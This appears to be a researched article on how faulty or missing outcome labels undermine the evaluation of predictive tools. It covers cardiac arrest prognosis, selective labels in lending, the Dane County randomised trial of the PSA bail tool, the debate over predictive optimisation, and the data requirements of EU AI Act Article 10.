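Counterfactual evaluation depends on finding similar people who received the other decision, but sometimes there are none. After a cardiac arrest, many patients reach hospital in a coma. If doctors see no hope of recovery, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The recorded death does not show whether the patient would have woken up if life support had continued.

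Much medical research counts deaths that follow a decision to stop treatment as failures to recover. A model trained on these labels learns to predict which patients doctors gave up on, and when it is tested on the same kind of labels, it scores higher for agreeing with those doctors. If doctors then consult the model, its predictions help cause the deaths that seem to confirm them.

#### Asking experts what would have happened

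Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 international specialists to judge these cases. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one US hospital, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another arrest. The specialists spent 1,032 hours reviewing the files in small groups. Each then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

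In 36% of cases, all the experts put the chance of recovery below 1%, which doctors often consider a reason to stop treatment. In 16%, all of them put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%. Without the experts' estimates, the data show only that between 26% and 86% of all the patients could have recovered.

The experts' answers were consistent when they saw 34 of the cases again at least a year later. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chances at 25% or below. This shows that experts recognise a clear recovery, but it is little evidence that they can tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance. The experts also knew that the other patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides doctors' mistakes. Experts from the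 treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders did.

#### Ten labels and ten different tools

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tested how much the choice of label matters. They used data from 2,676 patients at one US hospital, including 1,650 whose life support had been withdrawn, and trained ten models that differed only in how they handled those 1,650. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the share of patients withdrawn from life support for whom the model predicts at most a 1% chance of recovery.

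| Treatment of the unknown outcomes in training | AUC on known outcomes | Predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use every expert estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic expert estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The usual test cannot distinguish these models, yet a hospital that stopped treatment when the predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less would let half of these patients die under one model and almost none under another. For 323 patients, 19.6% of those with unknown outcomes, at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of at most 1% and another predicted more than 10%. Recalibrating the models would not make them agree, because they also rank patients differently. For 74 patients, at least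 one model ranked the patient in the bottom third for likely recovery and at least one other model ranked the same patient in the top third.

Part of the spread comes from how Schoeffer and colleagues coded the experts' estimates. They replaced each category with its highest value, so "above 0 and up to 1%" became 1%, and a single more optimistic colleague could lift a patient over the threshold. This does not vindicate the models, because we cannot tell from the known outcomes which coding is right either.

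#### Scoring certain and uncertain cases separately

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* applies its split evaluation to 2,497 patients from the same line of research. Of the 1,068 certain cases, 726 regained consciousness and left hospital, and 342 had a clearly poor outcome. The study scores predictions for these cases with AUC and the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. For the 1,429 uncertain cases, it reports the average gap between the model's prediction and the mean of the experts' estimates. Every prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that patient.

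The researchers also built a model with one setting for the weight on known poor outcomes and another for how closely the model must follow the experts on uncertain cases.

| Model | AUC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on certain cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Follows experts moderately | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
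| Follows experts closely | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

AUC hardly changes across the models, while the other columns change severalfold. The model trained only on patients whose outcomes are known differs from the experts by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because it overestimates the chance of recovery. Training it to follow the experts closely removes most of that gap but makes its probabilities much less accurate for patients whose outcomes are known. Predicting 68%, the share who recovered, for each of these patients would give a Brier score of 0.218, better than both models that follow the experts.

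A model can come close to the experts' estimates by giving nearly everyone a very low chance, because the experts placed most uncertain patients in the two lowest categories. The version that follows the experts most closely does roughly this, and it lowers its predictions even for patients whom all the experts had put above 1%. The researchers don't name a best model, and leave the hospital to weigh false hope against treatment stopped too soon.

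### Feedback after deployment

Once a tool is in use, it affects the records used to train its next version. Suppose a school adopts a tool that correctly predicts a 60% risk of failure for some group, and tutors everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. That year 20% of the group fail. The school retrains the tool on the new records, the prediction drops to 20%, and the tutoring stops. The next year 60% fail, and the cycle begins again. Each version's prediction matches the records it was trained on but not the outcomes that follow when the school acts on it.

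Counterfactual evaluation would avoid this problem, but it needs data on some flagged students who did not get tutors. A school that always follows the tool has no such students, and in general, the more closely staff follow a tool, the harder it is to check whether its predictions are right.

Liu and colleagues therefore argue that adopting a tool is a policy change and that evaluators should study it as one. They add that courts and agencies often introduce a tool alongside other reforms. An evaluator who sees the labels shift after launch cannot assume that the tool caused the shift.

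#### Retraining on accepted people only

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for settings in which the data depend on which model is in use. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's circumstances respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The tutoring cycle never settles because a small change that moves the score across 30% starts or stops all the tutoring. A stable model can also be far from the best one.

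*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that retraining can go wrong even if nobody responds to the model, when the lender sees repayment only for the people it accepts. In the paper's counterexample, all applicants would repay, but 90% are of one kind and 10% are of another. The model has a single setting, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. At 0, both kinds have a predicted repayment chance of 50%. Raising θ increases the prediction for the rare kind and lowers it for the common kind. The lender accepts anyone at 50% or above.

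If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best available setting of θ would be 0, because the common kind of applicant makes up most of the data. But at any setting above 0, the lender accepts only the rare kind. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model predicts a 95% chance of repayment for the rare kind and 5% for the common kind. Its predictions are right for every borrower on file, but the lender refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

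The example is artificial, and a model that could raise its prediction for everybody would avoid the problem. The example proves that retraining on accepted people is not guaranteed to work in general, but it doesn't show how often real lenders go this far wrong.

#### Fairness checks on accepted people

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that fairness checks are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who would repay, and a lender accepts 90 of them from one group and 50 from the other. Among accepted applicants, the share of good borrowers who got a loan is 100% in both groups by definition. The measured gap is therefore zero whatever the lender does, so retraining a system to keep this gap small does not push it to treat the groups alike.

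Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions helps only if the errors balance across groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when a lender compares the share of each group that would repay, the estimate for each group is off by its refusal rate times the average prediction error among those refused. If the lender refuses 20% of one group and 60% of the other, and the predictions for refused people are 10 points too low in both, the lender will see a 4-point gap between groups that would repay at the same rate.

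#### Retraining on the worst case

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* also proposes a remedy. The lender keeps the real outcomes of accepted applicants and assigns each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities. It then retrains on the worst case within those ranges. The paper proves that if retraining on complete outcomes would converge to a stable model, this procedure stays within a fixed distance of that model, and that this distance is smaller when the ranges are narrower.

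The ranges come from similar applicants whom the lender accepted at any time in the past. If applicants with a credit score of 600 repay 70% of the time, and the repayment rate can change by at most one percentage point for every ten points of score, then applicants at 550 repay between 65% and 75% of the time. In a simulated loan market with 400 rounds of retraining, the average range for refused applicants narrowed to between 16% and 24%. The resulting model came closer to the stable one than any of its competitors, including retraining on accepted borrowers and a method that reused data from earlier rounds. A doubly robust method did very badly, probably because a fixed cut-off gives refused applicants no chance of a loan.

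The simulation supplied the limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change. A real lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn that limit from the people it accepts, because it has no borrowers just below the cut-off, where the chance of repayment may drop sharply.

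## Collecting better outcomes and deciding whether the tool can be used

A lender that wants to know whether applicants below its cut-off would repay can lend to a random sample of them. Courts, hospitals and tax offices can also plan how they collect outcomes instead of relying on records from past decisions, though each method fixes only some of the faults in the data.

| Method | Fault it removes | Fault it leaves | Main cost | Ethical limit |
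|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random approvals or tests | Selective labels, selection bias and confounding | Errors in the outcome that is then recorded | Bad loans, or the price of extra tests | A court cannot release dangerous defendants by lot |
| Random audits | Events missing from the records because nobody looked | Events that the auditors also miss | Auditors' time | Most people audited have done nothing wrong |
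| Blinded expert review | Mistaken labels in cases with a full file | Anything the file omits | Expert hours | Strangers read private files |
| Confidential surveys | An unknown total of unrecorded events | False answers, and uncertainty about who had the event | Interviewers and a large sample | Honest answers could incriminate people |
| Randomised trial of the tool | Confounding when comparing decisions made with and without the tool | Errors in the outcome | Years of follow-up | Some people's cases go the worse way before anyone knows which way that is |

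### Random approvals and random audits

Suppose a lender refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants and then approves 40 of those 400 at random. If 10 of the 40 default, the estimated default rate among refused applicants is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 38%. Before the experiment, the rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Approving 160 applicants instead would halve the width of the interval, but the lender would expect 40 defaults instead of 10. The lender can save money by giving refused applicants near the cut-off a higher chance of approval and weighting the results accordingly, as long as every refused applicant has some chance.

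Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman describe an experiment of this kind in *Expanding Credit Access* (2010). A South African lender that charged about 200% annual interest reconsidered a random selection from several hundred applicants it had narrowly rejected. The extra loans left borrowers better off on average, and there was some evidence that the loans were profitable. Because the experiment included only narrowly rejected applicants, it provides little evidence about people the lender would never have considered.

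Random refusal of help is harder to defend than random approval, unless there is too little help to go round. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) propose partial lotteries for scarce opportunities, such as college places and research grants. An organisation sets a minimum standard and draws at random among those who meet it. They consider this a fairer way to choose when nobody can predict success accurately, but doubt that it suits bail, where equal treatment matters more. A partial lottery also gives an evaluator a group of qualified people who missed out by chance. The school that always follows its tutoring tool has no such group.

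Tax authorities use random audits because an ordinary audit finds evasion only where an inspector already suspected it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which the Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties such as employers also reported, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reported.

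Suppose a tax authority audits the 2,000 most suspicious of 100,000 returns and finds 1,000 evaders. It then audits a random 1,000 of the other 98,000 and finds 20. That implies about 1,960 evaders among the 98,000, so the first audits caught about a third of the total. The interval for that share is wide, from 26% to 47%, because evasion is rare among the remaining returns. The random audits also included 980 people who had done nothing wrong. If the auditors can't trace cash payments, the true number of evaders is higher.

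### Expert review and surveys

Expert review suits cases where the file holds more information than the label. The reviewers should not see the tool's score, the recorded label or, where possible, the decision. In the study of cardiac arrest patients, specialists spent 1,032 hours reviewing 1,431 patients, or about 43 minutes each. A validation sample of 200 cases would take about 143 hours at that rate. The specialists knew that these patients had died, but they were not told the outcome for 30 others who had recovered. Any hospital can run the same check by mixing in cases with known answers.

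Surveys can include events missing from official records. The US household survey of crime victims, for example, covers crimes that nobody reported to the police. But a national survey does not describe one county's defendants, and defendants may not answer honestly if the county asks them about their crimes.

Randomised response is a way of asking questions that protects the people who answer. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the total can still be used to estimate the true share. If 60% of 600 people say "yes", the estimate is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 20%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with a = 0.5 and b = 0, since the coin adds false records at a known rate. The coin also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is 4 percentage points instead of 1.6, so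 the county would need about six times as many respondents to match a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The result estimates the hidden share h, but it cannot correct any one person's label.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial of a decision tool leaves the decision with a person and randomises only whether that person sees the tool's output. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. At a first hearing, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the PSA only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not see the numbers in advance,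 so they could not steer a case into either group.

The early data cover 1,891 people's first arrests during the trial.

| | Cases | Signature bond, new crime recorded | Signature bond, none recorded | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the PSA | 943 | 211 | 494 | 238 |
| Judge saw the PSA | 948 | 202 | 503 | 243 |

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, which the records show. The other is requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which nobody can observe. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a trial can still measure how seeing the PSA changes the rate of both. Random assignment gives the two halves of the trial the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond,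 apart from chance. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or cash bail, so if the judge gives signature bonds to more of them after seeing the PSA, the number who get unnecessary cash bail must fall by the same amount.

In the table, the share of defendants with a signature bond and a new arrest falls from 22.4% to 21.3%. The share with a signature bond and no new arrest rises from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail falls by 0.7 points. Calculated from unrounded shares, total mistakes fall by 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9.0 to a rise of 5.5. The difference is not statistically significant under any weighting of the two mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, overall or by race or sex, using a slightly updated dataset and adjusting for defendants' characteristics.

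The method's main advantage over reweighting is that it makes no assumption about what the judge knew. It does assume that the defendant doesn't know whether the judge saw the PSA, and that one case doesn't affect the next. If a judge learned from the scores and applied the lessons to odd-numbered cases, where the scores weren't shown, the difference between the two groups would shrink. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce such spillovers.

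Randomising does not correct errors in the outcome label. Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases, the PSA leads the judge to set cash bail for 20 more people who would have offended, and changes nothing else. If the police would have arrested only 6 of the 20, the records will show 6 fewer new arrests and 14 fewer people released without a new arrest. The calculation will therefore count 6 better decisions and 14 worse ones. When the police catch fewer than half of offenders, a real improvement of this kind looks like harm.

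#### The tool without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the PSA's recommendations would have performed without the judge. The judge went against them in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. When the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, the outcome under a signature bond is missing, so the researchers could only bound the difference in performance. Even so, they found that following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail. A similar test of Llama 3, an open language model given the PSA's inputs, had the same result, though stronger models now exist.

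If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest, the judge does better than the PSA alone. At lower ratios, the data are not enough to tell which does better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the PSA was not reliably better at any of them.

#### The final results

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the completed trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The scores influenced decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received signature bonds when the judge saw the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. But the share of cases with new criminal activity was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, and violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

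Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations and call neither certain. The first is that the PSA sorts people poorly in Dane County, where the share who missed hearings rose only modestly from one score to the next. But those figures cover only people who spent some time out of jail, so the PSA would look weaker than it is if judges kept the riskiest high scorers in jail. The second is that cash bail itself has little effect on behavior. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, much of the cash bail that the interim analysis counted as correct prevented nothing, and even a perfectly accurate score could not have improved the outcomes much.

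A trial like this is easier to justify than random release because a judge decides every case, but it is slow. The county randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, followed them for two years, and received the final summary in January 2024, when the PSA had already been in general use for four years. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the county would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

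Trials of other tools have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and an earlier trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested programmes for jobseekers. The Georgia State result reflects the advising as well as the predictions, so it does not show how accurate the predictions were.

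### A reporting template

An evaluator can summarize a result in seven entries. The entries below are for the claim that the PSA helps the Dane County judge, using the early data.

| Entry | Dane County |
|---|---|
| Claim | Showing the judge the PSA reduces mistaken bail decisions |
| Target | Whether the defendant would commit a crime before the case ends, if given a signature bond |
| Proxy | A new arrest on record in that period |
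| Who lacks an outcome | The 481 defendants who received cash bail, 25% of the total |
| Assumed error | (1) None, or (2) the police arrest a random half of offenders in both halves of the trial and nobody innocent |
| Corrected figure | (1) 1.7 points fewer mistakes (from 9.0 fewer to 5.5 more), or (2) 3.9 points fewer (from 18.1 fewer to 10.3 more) |
| Reversal point | No arrest rate that is the same in both halves makes the improvement statistically significant |

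The second assumption doubles the recorded offenders among people with signature bonds, to 422 without the PSA and 404 with it, leaving 283 and 301 who did not offend. Allowing for missed offenders makes the PSA look better, but it widens the interval even more. The finding could change if the arrest rate differed between the two halves, for instance because the PSA led the court to supervise some people more closely. An evaluator who suspects this should vary the two rates separately.

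Each new claim needs its own entries. The claim that the judge does better than the PSA alone reverses at a cost ratio of 1.78. That ratio was calculated using arrests as the measure of crime. If many released people committed crimes without being caught, some of the cash bail that the PSA appeared to recommend unnecessarily was not a mistake, and the ratio would have to be recalculated.

### When nobody can validate the label

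For some labels, none of these methods works. No court will release people at random, few defendants will confess to a researcher, and a trial of the tool would still measure arrests rather than crimes. Scholars disagree about whether an organisation may use a tool when its labels cannot be improved.

Wang and colleagues define "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They hold that such tools are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. The public accepts these tools, they argue, because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. But a tool that predicts its label accurately may not accurately predict the outcome that matters, and if the gap between the two is related to race, the promise of fairness fails too. Social scientists also use imperfect proxies,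 but mostly to describe groups, whereas errors in these tools affect a particular person who is jailed or refused. Developers could run experiments in each place to find out what their tools achieve, but that would take years, and they could no longer promise a cheap product that works anywhere.

They chose eight consequential tools, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, from a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages. They checked each tool for seven faults and found some evidence of every fault in every tool. In 34 of the 56 combinations of tool and fault, though, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, meaning it comes from a similar tool or from their own reasoning. They attribute this to secrecy among developers and a shortage of research. They also describe an outside test of the Epic sepsis model, which found an AUC of 0.63, while the company had claimed between 0.76 and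 0.83. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

Two years earlier, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) made the opposing case in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. They agree that algorithmic tools have a poor record in criminal justice, and that many are no more accurate than people or change nothing. They blame the way the tools are built. Developers predict one outcome when judges care about several, ignore the missing outcomes of detained people, and give little thought to how judges will use a score. Buyers also cannot tell good tools from bad ones, and no regulator requires trials, as one would for a new drug. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that each of these faults can be fixed, and that the human decisions a tool would replace have faults too.

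They cite much evidence about those decisions. In the 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted reoffending for 960 defendants, and their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what happened over the next 20 years. Release rates in New York City differ by nearly 25 percentage points between the most and least lenient fifths of judges. Louisiana judges pass sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team loses unexpectedly. Algorithms can also be inspected and adjusted in ways that people cannot. New York's old release tool recommended release for 32% of Black and 41% of white defendants. The replacement, which Ludwig and Mullainathan's colleagues helped to build, recommended it for 83.9% of Black and 83.5% of white defendants. Judges who used the new tool still released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than Black defendants.

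Holding people and tools to the same standard is hard when the standard is a faulty label. A tool trained on arrests can learn where the police make them, and so beat a judge at predicting arrests without being any better at predicting crime. The Essex County comparison has this weakness because it also relies on recorded reoffending. The evidence about football and lenient judges avoids it by showing that similar cases get different decisions, whatever the right decision was. This is strong evidence that human decisions are arbitrary, but it does not show that a tool is more accurate, because a tool can treat similar cases alike and still be wrong.

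Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest letting the tool use the defendant's race, but this remedy depends on the label. They imagine a city where half of the arrests of minority residents are false and none of the arrests of white residents are. A tool given a defendant's race could learn that an old arrest is weaker evidence against a minority defendant and give it less weight. This works if the tool predicts missed hearings, which the court records itself. If it predicts new arrests, and the police go on making false ones, the label contains the same error as the input and the tool can't learn to discount old arrests. Ludwig and Mullainathan also suggest training on serious offences, where officers have less discretion, which fits the evidence on violent arrests.

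The two sides therefore differ least about outcomes such as missed hearings and most about outcomes such as drug arrests. How the score is used also matters. Wang and colleagues ask for more justification when the stakes are high, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A court that uses a doubtful score to decide who gets help attending a hearing risks wasting some of that help, but it needs much better evidence that the label measures what it is supposed to if it uses the score to jail people. Neither side defends the common practice of buying a tool because it did well on a held-out test. Wang and three colleagues wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, and all four later joined Imai, Ben-Michael and others in the paper by Liu and colleagues, which calls for judging tools by what happens when people use them.

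### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data behind "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text of the European Commission's *Article 10* page, as amended in July 2026, requires developers to manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that suit the system's purpose. Several of its demands concern labels:

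- Developers must formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".
- They must examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take appropriate measures against them.
- They must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.
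- The data must suit the system's purpose and represent the people concerned well enough. "To the best extent possible", they must also have no errors or gaps.

The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out "to the best extent possible" and says the data must be free of errors, but the summary has no legal force. Recital 67, which explains the article, adds that the data sets include the labels, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

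Arrest records could be free of clerical errors and still measure crime poorly, so for proxies the duty to state assumptions may matter more than the duty about errors. The first four entries of the template would help a developer state them. But Article 10 sets no limit on label error and does not require corrected figures or bounds. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules leave the method of detecting bias completely undefined. For high-risk systems built without training a model on data, the requirements apply only to the testing data.

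These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit, hiring and law enforcement, must now comply from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products.
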